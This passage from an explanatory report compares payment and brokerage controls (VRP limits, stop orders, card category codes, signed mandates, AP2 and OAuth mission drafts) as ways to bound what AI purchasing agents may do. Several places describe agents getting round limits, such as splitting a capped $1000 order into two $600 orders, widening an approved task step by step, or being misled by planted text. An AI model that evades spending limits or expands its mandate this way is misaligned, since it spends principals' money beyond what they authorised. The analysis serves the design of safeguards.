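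This reasoning depends on narrow limits. OBIE warns that unreasonably permissive limits would undermine the provider's claim to have explicit consent. A principal who consents to payments of up to £50,000 a month for an electricity bill has set a limit, but it's hard to call that a decision about any particular payment. The standard's fields are also looser than the legal reasoning. In September 2021 OBIE removed a field for the frequency of payments, calling the change an erratum, so the £50,000 consent would permit 500 payments of £1 in a month.

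OBIE also describes a version in which the payee isn't fixed. The provider then has to authenticate the customer for each payment, under a contract with the bank, and in 2021 OBIE knew of no one who had done this. An agent that picks a seller and pays without asking therefore fits neither version. The fixed-payee version would fit if the principal named the box office in advance.

### Counting to £500

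Suppose the electricity consent begins on the first of the month, and the provider sends payments of £200, £200 and £150.

| Payment | Within £200 limit? | Month's total if paid | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | Yes | £200 | Pays |
| £200 | Yes | £400 | Pays |
| £150 | Yes | £550 | Refuses, over the monthly limit |

Each payment is acceptable by itself, but the bank can refuse the last one because it holds the account and has seen the other two. The provider has to keep track of the payments too, because under the rules in Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, it must not submit a payment outside the limits, and the bank must not carry one out.

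Two parties that each keep a running total must calculate it the same way, and a good part of the FAQs covers how. Rejected payments don't count, so after the refusal the total is still £400 and a £100 payment would go through. Refunds don't reduce the total, so if Northside returned one of the £200 payments, it would stay at £400.

If the limit applies to calendar months, a consent that starts partway through a month gets a proportionate share of that month's limit. Had this one started on 16 November, with 15 of the month's 30 days left, its limit for November would have been £250, and the bank would already have refused the second £200. If the period instead runs from the date of the consent, the first month gets the full limit. These rules are easy to program, but "£500 a month" has several reasonable meanings, and the customer is unlikely to have thought about any of them.

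The bank applies each consent's limit separately. A customer can give several consents for the same payee, through one provider or many, and two consents of £500 together allow £1000. An agent that persuaded its principal to approve a second consent could spend up to that limit as well.

The customer can withdraw consent through the provider or the bank. If they use the provider, it tells the bank, which deletes the consent, and the customer must set up a new one to resume payments. Withdrawing through the bank instead removes the provider's access, which the customer can later restore by authenticating the same consent with its limits unchanged. Neither route stops a payment that the provider has already sent. A consent with no expiry date lasts indefinitely, even if it goes unused for more than a year. Providers are supposed to look out for dormant consents and decide whether to notify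 the customer or cancel the consent.

### Commercial use

Until recently, UK banks had to support variable recurring payments only for sweeping, or moving money automatically between a customer's own accounts. Payments to businesses depended on commercial agreements. In December 2025 the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, expected the first live payments under an industry scheme in the first quarter of 2026 (*Commercial variable recurring payments*, 2025). The Paypers (2026) reports that the scheme, the UK Payments Initiative, announced its launch on 2 June 2026, starting with payments to government bodies, utilities, charities and financial services firms.

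VRPs of all kinds make up about 16% of UK open banking payments, according to FCA figures that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) cites. The Paypers reports more than 37 million open banking payments a month, which would mean roughly six million VRPs. Given the earlier rules, most of these are presumably transfers between people's own accounts, so they are better evidence that the limits work technically than that they hold up in disputes with sellers.

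### Direct debits and the right to a refund

The SEPA direct debit, the standard way to pay bills in euros, protects the payer mainly after the payment. The payer signs a mandate that names the creditor and the account to charge. The creditor keeps the mandate, which in its standard form sets no maximum amount. The creditor then collects whatever it says the payer owes, normally after giving notice. Payers can separately ask their bank to cap or block collections.

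Articles 76 and 77 of PSD2 give the payer eight weeks to demand a refund of a direct debit without giving a reason. If the payer never authorised the collection, the period is 13 months. The separate scheme for payments between businesses has no refund right for authorised collections.

If Northside tries to collect £150 too much under a VRP consent, the bank blocks the payment, whereas a direct debit for €150 too much goes through and the payer has to notice the error. But if a cold winter pushes a correct bill above the limit, the VRP fails and the bill goes unpaid, while a direct debit goes through. A payer who reclaims a direct debit for a correct bill still owes the money.

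PSD2 has a weaker refund right for other payments that the payee initiates, such as a card charge whose exact amount the payer didn't approve. The payer can reclaim the money if the amount exceeds what they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, the contract and the circumstances. This rule comes much closer to testing what the payer meant than any limit in a VRP consent does, but a person has to apply it after the payment.

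A refund right would protect a principal whose agent bought tickets for the wrong night, but the loss would fall on a seller who delivered exactly what the agent ordered and may not be able to resell the seats. A refund can't undo many of the things agents do, such as sending a confidential file.

### Why a few fields are enough for bills

For an electricity bill, the payee and the amount describe nearly the whole purpose of the payment. Northside sells electricity, so a payment to Northside is for electricity, and only the amount is left to specify. AP2's budget and recurrence limits and India's card e-mandates rely on similar fields. A box office sells tickets to hundreds of events through the same account, so the payee and the amount don't show which concert a payment is for.

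UK open banking includes one field about purpose, in which the provider must declare whether a consent is for sweeping. The bank has trouble checking this because it can see the destination account but can't easily see who ultimately owns the money there or what happens to it next. The FAQs therefore explain that a savings account qualifies unless it automatically passes the money on into investments, and that a business loan qualifies only if it is an alternative to an overdraft. The provider must be able to prove its declaration if challenged. If the bank and provider still disagree, the standards body asks both for evidence and recommends an answer.

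## Brokerage orders and company card controls

An instruction to pay an electricity bill needs little more than a payee and a cap. Instructions to trade shares are harder to specify because the price keeps moving between the instruction and the trade. Stockbrokers offer a short list of standard orders for this, and US regulators add rules for what the orders leave unspecified. Companies control card spending in much the same way, with software that enforces a few limits on each charge and someone who reads the receipts later.

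### A short vocabulary for trades

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin for investors that its staff revised in August 2026, defines the common orders:

- A market order buys or sells right away at the best available price, whatever that turns out to be.
- A limit order sets the worst acceptable price. An order to buy at $10 can go through at $10 or less, or may never go through.
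- A stop order waits until the share reaches a set price, then becomes a market order.
- A stop-limit order also waits for a set price, but then becomes a limit order. It therefore carries two prices, one to trigger it and one to bound the sale.

Other instructions cover time and quantity. An order is a day order by default, which means it generally expires when regular trading closes. A good-til-canceled order stays open longer, although brokers may set their own time limit. A fill-or-kill order must be filled immediately and in full, or not at all.

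Someone who wants two concert tickets or none is asking for something like a fill-or-kill order, which would stop an agent from buying one ticket and then failing to find the other. Limit orders don't suit tickets as well. A limit order states one price per share, which is enough because all shares of the same class are identical. A $600 seat and a $400 seat are different goods, and no order type has a term for a seat's distance from the stage.

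### "Get me out if it falls to 90"

Suppose a customer owns 100 shares trading at $96 and tells a broker, "get me out if it falls to 90." The company reports bad news overnight, and the shares open at $80 the next morning. The outcome depends on how the broker wrote the instruction down.

| Order on record | Result when the shares open at $80 |
|---|---|
| Stop at $90, good-til-canceled | The order triggers and sells near $80 |
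| Stop-limit at $90/$88, good-til-canceled | The order triggers but cannot sell unless the price recovers to $88 |
| Stop at $90, day order from the previous day | The order lapsed at the previous close, so nothing happens |

The stop order brings in about $8,000. The stop-limit order leaves the customer holding shares that might recover to $95 or fall to $60. In both cases the broker did what the record required, and the customer's sentence could support either order. "Get me out" suggests selling at any price, while "90" suggests that the customer expected about $9,000. The two orders usually give similar results, because a share that slides gradually through $90 gives both a chance to sell close to that price.

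The SEC's *Stop, Stop-Limit, and Trailing Stop Orders* warns investors about this gap between the trigger and the sale price. It also warns that a brief dip can trigger a stop and sell the shares for much less than they are worth by the close. Some brokers use the price of the last trade to decide whether a share has reached $90, and others use quoted prices. If the last trade was at $90.10 and the latest quote is $89.95, the same stop order can trigger at one firm but not at another.

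Brokerage orders can express somewhat more than a fixed price. A trailing stop rises with the share price and stays put when the price falls. In the SEC's example, an investor buys at $20 and, when the price is $22, sets a stop that trails it by $1. The share peaks at $24, which moves the stop to $23, and the order sells when the price drops back there. This comes fairly close to "let it run, but protect what I've made", though a passing dip of $1 would trigger the sale just as the start of a collapse would.

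### Leaving the decision to the broker

The customer can also leave some of the judgment to a person. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC, sets the conditions for this in Rule 3260 (*3260. Discretionary Accounts*).

Before choosing trades on a customer's behalf, a broker needs written authority that names the individuals who may use it. The firm must accept the account in writing, promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and review the account frequently. The reviewer looks for trading that is excessive in size or frequency given the customer's resources and the character of the account, though the rule sets no numerical limit.

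These requirements don't apply if the customer has specified the security and a definite amount, and has left the broker to decide only the price or the time. "Buy 100 shares of XYZ when the price looks good" therefore needs no written authority, but "put $5,000 into something in energy" does. Freedom over time and price also ends with the business day, unless the customer signs and dates an instruction to the contrary. (Institutions can leave such orders open for longer.)

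A broker with discretion over the price who saw the shares open at $80 could sell at once or wait a few hours for a rebound, but that authority would be gone by evening. The exception would help less with the tickets, because an agent told to find good seats is choosing what to buy, while one told to buy two seats in block A for 12 December has discretion only over time and price.

### The duty to get a good price

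A broker with no say over an order's price or timing usually still chooses where to carry it out. The same shares trade on several markets at slightly different prices. FINRA's rule *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a firm to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". Whether a firm has been diligent depends on factors including the share's volatility, the order's size, the number of markets the firm checked and the customer's terms.

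For the sale at $80, this duty covers whether another market was paying $80.20 at that moment, but not whether the customer would have preferred to keep the shares.

A firm that doesn't review execution order by order must review it at least every quarter, for each security and each type of order. It compares its results with what competing markets could have given, including price, speed and the likelihood that a limit order goes through. If it finds material differences, it must change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. The firm's duty to look for a better market covers only what the customer's instructions leave open. A customer who tells the firm to use a particular market releases it from that duty, but the firm must still follow the order's terms promptly.

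Reviewers can apply such a loosely worded standard because markets publish prices, so anyone can later check which prices were available at 9:31. No similar benchmark exists for judging whether concert seats were "close to the stage".

SEC Rule 611 aims to prevent trades at a worse price than another market is displaying, which software can test. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) explains that the SEC has proposed rescinding the rule and expects the broader duty of best execution to keep protecting customers. If the rule is rescinded, more will depend on that duty.

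### What the order ticket records

SEC Rule 17a-3 (eCFR, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires a brokerage firm to write a memorandum of every order, including orders that never go through. The memorandum must show the order's terms and any changes to them, the account, the person responsible, when the firm received and transmitted the order, and the price. If the firm used its own discretion, it must mark the order as discretionary.

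The rule doesn't require the memorandum to give the reason for an order. If the customer complains about the sale at $80, the memorandum shows a stop at $90, the times and the price, but it need not include the words "get me out." Whether the broker should have asked what those words meant is a question of agency law that the memorandum won't settle.

The closest thing to a purpose is in a separate account record, which the firm must keep for many individual customers and which includes income, net worth and investment objectives. The firm must send the customer a copy within 30 days of opening the account and at least every 36 months afterward, with an explanation of the terms used for the objectives and a request to correct any mistakes. It must also send a new copy when the objectives change. Most delegation schemes for agents have no similar regular request for corrections.

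These objectives are broad, so they help a reviewer spot a retiree's account full of speculative trades more than they help in judging any single order. The requirement also covers only accounts for which the firm has recently had to judge whether investments were suitable, so a customer who picks their own shares through an app may have no objectives on file.

### When software places the order

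Regulators have so far applied existing rules to AI agents. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC and FINRA consider firms' obligations unchanged when they use generative AI for investment advice. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, lists the risk that an agent will act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". That wording usefully separates what the user meant from what the user allowed, but the section offers firms suggestions and adds no new rule. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, included trade execution among the uses that firms had begun to explore by January 2026, and stated that the post created no new requirements.

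In May, Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage app, began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a dedicated account. An agent can trade only with the money the customer puts there. The customer is notified of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. In its terms, Robinhood puts the risk of the agent's orders on the customer and says it doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. By early July, according to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts and were mostly experimenting with them. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total.

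This arrangement keeps the checkable limit but drops much of the required human oversight. Rule 3260 applies when a firm, its employee or its agent has discretion over an account. Robinhood's terms treat the AI as the customer's agent. If that holds, nobody at the firm would have to approve the AI's choices or review the account for excessive trading. The rules are also written for human delegates. Written authority goes to "stated individuals", and Rule 17a-3 requires the dated signature of each natural person who receives discretion.

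Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats wrote to the SEC in June to ask whether using a third-party agent changes a broker's duties on supervision, records and best execution, and requested answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public reply by 13 August. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that in September Robinhood introduced its own trading agents for millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. This made the question more pressing, because it is harder to describe an agent as the customer's own when the broker supplies it.

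Robinhood also promises that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. The customer's request would be a real record of intent. But with an outside agent, the customer may have typed that request into another company's app, and the announcement doesn't explain how Robinhood would get it.

### What a company card can check

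When an employee pays with a company card, the seller's bank sends a request through the card network to the card's issuer, which approves or declines it within seconds. The request includes the amount, the seller's name and a merchant category code, which is a four-digit number for the seller's main line of business. A company can allow only certain codes and cap spending per transaction, per day or per month.

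The code describes the seller, not the purchase. Code 7922 covers theatrical producers and ticket agencies, so a card restricted to 7922 and $1000 would allow two tickets for the wrong night, or for a musical. If the concert hall belongs to a museum, its bank may have given it a museum's code, and the card would block the tickets the principal wanted. A supermarket's code covers gift cards as well as vegetables, and a hotel's may cover the room, dinner and the spa. The code is still a decent filter against obviously wrong sellers, such as casinos.

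Alongside the trading accounts, Robinhood launched a card for agents that gives the agent its own virtual card number with a spending limit. Customers can require approval for every purchase or only for those above a chosen amount, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* (2026). An approval threshold below the spending limit works like a pair of `auto` and `confirm` grants in Mandato.

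One of Robinhood's examples is a request for "a 5-star rated, durable dog toy for no more than $30". The card can enforce the $30 limit, but the agent has to judge the rest, and the customer finds out whether the toy is durable only once the dog has used it.

### Splitting a purchase

A limit on each transaction does not stop a buyer from making two transactions. The best evidence comes from the US government, whose employees use purchase cards for small orders that are exempt from many procurement rules. The threshold for those orders was $2,500 in 1994 and rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*.

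One audit at the Department of Veterans Affairs found a cardholder who bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and, 22 minutes later, 16 more from the same vendor at the same price. Each purchase was under the $3,000 limit, but together they cost about $5,800. The auditors found 37 split purchases in a sample of 130, according to FEDweek, a newsletter for federal employees. They projected only about 100 unauthorized purchases among the 5,100 in the period, so the sample probably concentrated on suspicious ones.

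The VA inspector general's *Review of Potential Inappropriate Split Purchasing* found a more serious problem in New Jersey, where 64 of the 76 transactions examined were improper splits. The inspectors estimated that staff made about 4,750 improper splits, worth $8.9 million, between December 2012 and May 2014. They blamed disregard for the controls and weak oversight by managers.

Software can search for splits. For the 2019 fiscal year, the inspector general's staff compared details such as the date, seller and card number across more than 7 million purchases. FEDweek reports that they flagged some 226,000 potential splits worth over $560 million. That is roughly 3% of the transactions and 11% of the money. The flagged purchases still need checking, since two identical orders on the same day may serve two wards that each ran out of cables.

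Whoever writes a matching rule also has to guess how people will split purchases. In a Commerce Department case that FEDweek describes, a manager had five employees divide monthly telecommunications invoices among their cards, so a search that compares purchases on one card would miss the split. VA OIG (2017) reported routine purchases of restroom supplies that had continued year after year since a contract expired. Catching those requires years of purchase records and a judgment about when many small orders amount to one large need.

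An AI agent that hits a $1000 limit and then places two orders of $600 has done what those cardholders did, though perhaps without meaning to evade the limit. A company could issue a separate virtual card for each task, with a cap on the card's total spending. Splitting an order would then not get around the cap, provided the agent couldn't get a second card.

### Reading the receipts

Card programs depend on later review to catch what the limits miss. The cardholder keeps the receipt, and an approving official compares it with the purchase. *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, tested how often this worked. Auditors asked for evidence that an official had properly authorized each purchase and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. Agencies couldn't provide this evidence for 48% of purchases over $2,500 and 41% of smaller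 ones, according to Washington Technology's news summary, *GAO* (2008).

Losses from missed reviews can build up for years. An Agriculture Department employee spent $642,000 on personal goods and services over six years, using checks linked to a purchase card account. Paying by check bypasses the category codes, so only a person reviewing the spending was likely to notice.

A later audit of small purchases, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards*, found incomplete approval documents in 22% of its sample. The two audits used different tests, so the drop from 41% doesn't measure an improvement. GAO found little evidence of potential fraud this time. Most of the purchases with incomplete documents were probably fine, but a reviewer couldn't confirm that from the records.

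Federal guidance asks cardholders to keep the purchase request and the approval that came before the purchase. Together these are close to a record of intent, since they show what somebody wanted and who agreed to it. Software could reliably attach both to every charge, which would fix the paperwork, but someone would still have to read it. The VA's auditors found too many cardholders assigned to each approving official, and an agent making hundreds of purchases a day would add much more to each official's workload.

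## Signing an instruction written in plain language

A purchase request filed with a card receipt shows what somebody wanted, but someone could have written it after the purchase. A signature made beforehand removes that doubt, and it works on an ordinary sentence as well as on a list of limits. For the tickets, the principal might sign this:

> Buy two tickets to this concert when they go on sale, and make sure we're close to the main stage. Spend no more than $1000.

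### From a sentence to evidence

The principal's app first fixes exactly what the principal will sign. It puts the sentence in a record with the agent's identifier, the time of approval and an expiry time:

```
{
  "agent": "assistant@agent.example",
  "approved_at": "2026-12-05T14:30:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-12T18:00:00Z",
  "description": "Buy two tickets to this concert when ..."
}
```

The app turns the record into bytes, hashes them and signs the hash with the principal's secret key. When the agent orders tickets, it sends the seller the hash and the signature, and perhaps the text as well. The seller keeps them with the order. If the principal later complains about the seats, an arbitrator can hash the record, compare the result with the hash in the order and check the signature. If both checks succeed, the wording of the instruction is settled, though the two sides may still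 disagree about what it means.

Someone has to keep the signed text, because it can't be recovered from its hash. Public keys can also become unavailable. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a proposed authorization system for agents by the editor of the OAuth 2.0 standard, uses short-lived keys that agent providers eventually stop publishing. Anyone who may need the evidence later should archive the signed request, the key and a trusted timestamp while the key is still available.

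Many people have no signing key, so a server often signs for them. In *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that the server asking for consent should record the text it displayed, and how and when the user confirmed it. The server would then sign this record and include it in the access token. They acknowledge that the signature doesn't independently prove consent, because the server controls both the screen and the key and could invent a confirmation. Where that matters, they recommend adding the user's own signature.

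### Getting the same bytes twice

Hashes are sensitive to differences that people and programs normally ignore. These two lines of JSON, the common text format for structured data, have the same content but different hashes:

```
{"quantity": 2, "max_total": 1000.00}
{"max_total":1000,"quantity":2}
```

RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, prevents this by giving each JSON object one standard written form. It removes the spaces between items, sorts the field names and writes each number in a fixed way. It converts both lines above to the second one. The signer and the verifier each apply the rules before hashing.

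UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds AP2 mandates to a protocol for shopping through agents, explains when canonicalization is worthwhile. An ordinary web request doesn't need it because the receiver checks the signature immediately, on the bytes that arrived. A mandate may pass from a shopping platform to a seller, a payment processor and a card network, and each may store it in a database and write it out again differently. Months later, a verifier still has to reconstruct the signed bytes, including any fields it doesn't recognise, because dropping one changes the hash.

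Two programs can both follow RFC 8785 and still produce different hashes. If a record contains `max_total` twice, one program may keep the first value and another the last, so McGuinness requires servers to reject duplicate names. RFC 8785 also leaves lists in their original order, so `["A","B"]` and `["B","A"]` have different hashes even if the order of the seating blocks doesn't matter. McGuinness therefore requires servers to write each list in a fixed order.

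Hardt avoids canonicalization. The service that approves a task stores the exact bytes of the record and gives the agent those bytes in encoded form, so nobody has to rebuild them. This is simpler and less error-prone, but it depends on one party keeping the original.

With either method, the check fails if the sentence is edited. RFC 8785 doesn't alter the characters in a piece of text, so if an app replaces the straight apostrophe in "we're" with a curly one, the hash changes.

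### What the signature settles

A signature on a plain-language instruction shows whose key approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. The record also gives a time, which is only as reliable as the clock of whoever wrote the record. If the text is ambiguous, the signature commits the principal to the words but doesn't settle which reading of them is right.

How much this matters depends on the purchase. If the agent buys the $980 pair at the back of the hall, the signed sentence is strong evidence for the principal, because no sensible reading of "close to the main stage" includes the last row. A token that limits only the payee and the amount does not record that wish. Anyone who sees both orders can also tell from the signed sentence that the two separate $600 tickets violate the instruction.

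Seats in row 12 are harder to judge. In a hall with 15 rows they are near the back, but in an arena they may be among the best available. If the principal meant the first five rows and the agent took the nearest seats left, the signature can't help decide who is right.

In the case of the tickets for the wrong night, the signed sentence is worse evidence than a record with an event identifier, because the sentence doesn't include the listing that "this concert" referred to.

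The missing listing is one example of context that a signed instruction can leave out. Suppose the principal mentioned an hour earlier that their friend uses a wheelchair, and the agent buys seats up two flights of stairs. The signed text doesn't include the earlier message. Signing the whole conversation would include it, but would also include ideas the principal had since dropped and reveal far more to anyone who receives the text. The company operating the agent also gives it instructions, and Nelson, who proposes signed "delegation receipts", points out that those instructions may differ from what the user believes they authorised.

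Software also fills gaps with defaults. Liu and colleagues let a server label how much it interpreted a request, on a scale of none, low, medium or high. In their example of medium interpretation, a user asks for cheap headphones and the system turns "cheap" into a ceiling of $50. The label lets a later reader see that somebody's judgment went into the number. But the server's signature on the consent record doesn't cover the label. Only the access token's signature does, so the label is unprotected once the record is taken out of the token.

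The signed text doesn't identify which model processed it. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2026) defines a hash over an agent's configuration, including its system prompt, tools and model parameters. Adding this hash to an order would help show whether the operator had changed the agent's setup since the principal signed. An arbitrator still couldn't replay the decision with confidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same text.

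A signed original is most useful when several agents handle a task in turn. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent can reinterpret an ambiguous instruction until the final action no longer fits the original, even though every message was well formed. Some agent frameworks can also pass on only the last agent's reply, which may leave out a limit the principal set. If the signed sentence travels with the task, the agent that places the order can compare its plan with the principal's words.

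### What you see is what you sign

A person signing an electronic document reads what is on the screen, but the signature covers the file's bytes. Cryptographers discussed this problem under the name "what you see is what you sign" in the late 1990s, when businesses were starting to sign electronic documents. A word-processor file can contain a field that displays today's date. Someone who signs the file on Monday and opens it on Friday sees a different date, but the signature is still valid because the bytes haven't changed. A dishonest author could use similar features to change the price a document displays.

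The same problem has cost blockchain users more. An Ethereum transaction is a string of data meant for a program, and hardware wallets often showed it in a form few people could read. Signing it anyway became known as blind signing. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after tampering with a web page that its staff used to approve transfers. The page showed a routine transfer while the staff's hardware wallets signed a different transaction.

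Two Ethereum proposals deal with parts of this. EIP-712 (2017) lets an application ask for a signature on named fields, such as a recipient and an amount. The wallet can display those fields and hash them together with details that tie the request to one application. The values may still be hard to read. For example, 1000 USDC, a digital dollar, appears as 1000000000. ERC-7730 (2024) defines a file that specifies how wallets should label and format each value. The user's signature doesn't cover that file, so the wallet has to get it from a source it trusts.

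*Presentation Binding for Human-Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) applies a similar idea to approvals of agents' actions. Software generates the displayed text from the signed action by fixed rules that don't depend on the clock, the language setting or anything else outside the action. A verifier can apply the same rules to recover the text that the screen should have shown. The signing app also signs a statement of what it displayed. If that statement lists "$1.00" for a transfer of $82,000, the verifier can easily detect the mismatch.

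A malicious app could make that statement falsely, and Schrock states that nothing purely digital closes this gap. Special hardware can narrow it. Android's Protected Confirmation shows the prompt in a part of the phone isolated from ordinary apps, then signs the exact text it showed.

A plain sentence has an advantage here because the screen can show exactly the text that the key signs, but some text can still be hidden from the principal. AAuth uses Markdown for its task descriptions, which formats text with ordinary characters and can contain comments that a formatted page hides. The principal would not see a comment permitting resale tickets at any price, but a language model reading the raw text would. McGuinness requires approval screens to show supplied text as plain characters, never as formatting, which is a sensible rule for any signed instruction. McGuinness also recommends guarding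 against characters that reverse the direction of text or imitate other letters.

### Missions in OAuth-style systems

Hardt and McGuinness each propose attaching an approved task, called a mission, to an agent's tokens, but they disagree about what the task's text is for. Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts with no official standing.

In AAuth, the mission is the text itself. The agent proposes a description to a person server, a service that the person chooses to handle approvals for their agents. In Hardt's example, the agent must plan a trip to Japan for two adults with a "budget around $5k" and propose an itinerary before booking. The person can question the agent or change the wording before approving it. The person server then stores the approved record and puts its hash in the tokens that the agent presents to airlines and hotels. The hash prevents the server from attaching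 different text to the mission later, which an ordinary reference number would allow.

Airlines and hotels see only the hash and the identity of the person server. When the agent needs a new authorization from one of them, the person server compares the request with the mission and a log of what the agent has done. It can decide itself, ask the person, or refer the question to another system, including an AI model. The record may list approved tools, but Hardt states that the protocol does not enforce the list.

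The approved text never changes. If the hotel is full, the agent submits an update, and the person server may accept it or ask the person first. Anyone who later reviews the mission has to read the original and every accepted update. Hardt warns that an agent could win approval for a modest task and then widen it in small steps, so the server should show the person the whole history with each new request.

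A weakness of this design in the ticket example is that if the agent asks only for permission to place an order with the box office, the person server has no seat information to compare with "close to the main stage". Hardt argues that the person server is the only party with the full context, but that is only partly true here, because the seller, not the server, knows where row 12 is.

McGuinness's draft uses the text as an explanation and relies on structured permissions for enforcement. The agent submits a goal of up to 4096 characters, along with the services it needs and an expiry date. An authorization server turns this into specific permissions, which the person approves. In one example, the goal is to reconcile a quarter's invoices and post adjustments under $500. The resulting permissions allow reading invoices from that quarter and writing journal entries of up to $500. The draft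 forbids approval screens that show the goal without the permissions.

The server hashes the goal and the permissions separately. Tokens carry the permissions, or a narrower set, along with the hash of the full set. The goal and its hash stay in the server's record for auditors. McGuinness notes that neither hash proves that the person understood the task or that the server displayed it faithfully. He also accepts, as a matter of local policy, that two servers may derive different permissions from the same goal.

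| | What the person approves | What reaches the seller | Who applies the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt | The task description | A hash of the description | The person server, or whoever it asks |
| McGuinness | Permissions derived from the goal | The permissions and a hash of them | The authorization server, before the agent acts |
| Liu and colleagues | The sentence on the consent screen | That sentence, signed by the server | Whoever later reviews the record |

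In another OAuth proposal, *Agent Operation Authorization*, Liu and Zhu (2025) had the agent submit the user's instruction as a signed credential beside the structured request. The March 2026 version of the draft, *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), removed the instruction from the request. The agent may instead include a hash or identifier of it, which the server can use to show the person their original wording during approval.

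### When the text is worth keeping

Hardt's main argument for text is that shared vocabularies for permissions haven't scaled. Rich Authorization Requests work when a client and one server agree on the fields, but agreeing on fields for every kind of service is a much larger job. No list of fields covers all the circumstances that determine whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip.

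Text is also more likely than a structured limit to stay accurate when circumstances change. Suppose the principal approves seats in blocks A to C, and the promoter then moves the concert to a hall where those blocks are at the back. The structured limit would allow the seats the principal wanted to avoid, while "close to the main stage" would still describe what they want.

The drawback is that verifiers may disagree about what the text means, which Yossif's requirements rule out. AAuth avoids this by having one party decide, so sellers can't check purchases for themselves. If a language model makes the decision, a malicious message that misleads the agent may also mislead the model, as McGuinness points out in an essay on agent authorization. These are good reasons not to approve a payment based on a plain-language instruction alone, but much weaker objections to keeping the instruction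 as evidence alongside limits that code can check.

Using an instruction as evidence can also expose private information, such as a medical condition, a business plan or the most the principal is willing to pay. Sending the seller only a hash hides the text, but someone who can guess the wording can hash each guess and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the record before hashing it prevents this. AAuth requires the record to include a timestamp and the agent's identifier but not a random string, though a person server may add one.

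Hiding the text also weakens the seller's position, because the seller can't check whether a purchase contradicts the instruction when it accepts the order. In a dispute, it depends on the principal's side to produce the text. The person server holds the instructions and history of every mission it manages, and Hardt acknowledges that this makes it an attractive target for attackers.

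## Mandates that combine text and checkable terms

A record that combines an instruction with limits that code can check needs a way to link them. An early example comes from the 1990s, when the programmer Ian Grigg helped build Ricardo, a system for trading bonds and other assets as digital tokens, and had to state what each token entitled its holder to. His solution, now called a Ricardian contract, was a single text file containing the legal terms in ordinary prose and labelled values, such as the issuer's signing keys, that a program could read. The issuer signed the file, and every payment included the file's hash.

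A mandate for the tickets could take the same form (the layout is invented for illustration):

```
[instruction]
Buy two tickets to this concert when they go on sale, and make
sure we're close to the main stage. Spend no more than $1000.
```

[terms]
event     = hall-17-2026-12-12
quantity  = 2
max_total = 1000.00 USD
```

One signature covers both the text and the checkable terms, so nobody can replace either one later. The signature doesn't settle which part takes precedence if they conflict. Suppose someone mistakenly enters a spending limit of 10000.00 in the terms, and the agent spends $1,400. A program that reads only the terms would accept the order, while a person reading the whole file would see that the text sets a lower limit.

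Contracts written in two languages often name the version that prevails, but a mandate doesn't work well if either the text or the terms always prevail. If the terms always win, the typing error costs the principal $400. If the text always wins, a seller that checked every term can still lose the sale over a sentence it couldn't reliably interpret. It would be fairer to use the terms to decide whether the seller may accept the order, and the text to decide what the agent's provider owes the principal.

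Checkable terms probably omit something in the text more often than they contradict it. The terms above contain nothing about seats, so they don't contradict the text, but a program checking them would still accept the pair at the back of the hall.

### AP2 in 2025

The first version of AP2 relied heavily on text. The principal signed an "intent mandate" for purchases the agent would make in their absence. According to AP2's *Core Concepts*, the mandate held the permitted payment methods, parameters such as product categories, an expiry time and the agent's understanding of the request in plain language.

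In AP2's sample message from that version, the text is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", but the record doesn't include the size. The lists of sellers and product codes are null, which presumably allows any seller and any product. The other fields require the shoes to be refundable and the agent to act before 15:00 UTC on 16 September 2025. A program checking only those fields would accept refundable blue sandals for $5,000. The sample has no price field, so the $1,000 limit on the tickets would have appeared only in the text.

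The sample also has a setting that makes the principal confirm the basket before the purchase, and it is switched off.

### Typed constraints in version 0.2

In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 of AP2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open authentication standards. Version 0.2 drops the plain-language field. The principal instead signs mandates made up of constraints, each with a named type, fixed fields and a rule for evaluating it.

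AP2's documentation gives no reason for dropping the text, but two rules in the new version suggest one. All validation must happen in ordinary code, even at a seller that otherwise uses a language model, and anyone who defines a new constraint must supply an algorithm for evaluating it, which nobody can do for "cool". Privacy may also have played a part, since the documentation lists conversational prompts among the things AP2 should protect. The principle that trust should not depend on interpreting a model's ambiguous output doesn't explain the change, because the 2025 version had both that principle and the text field.

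The principal now signs two open mandates, which set limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find. The open checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and the seller checks it. The open payment mandate limits how the agent may pay, and the payment firms check it. Before signing, the principal reviews both on a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model. Once the agent has found tickets, it signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that specific order.

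For the concert, the main constraints might look like this (the layout is simplified):

```
open checkout mandate
  checkout.allowed_merchants:  Hall 17 Box Office
  checkout.line_items:
    quantity: 2
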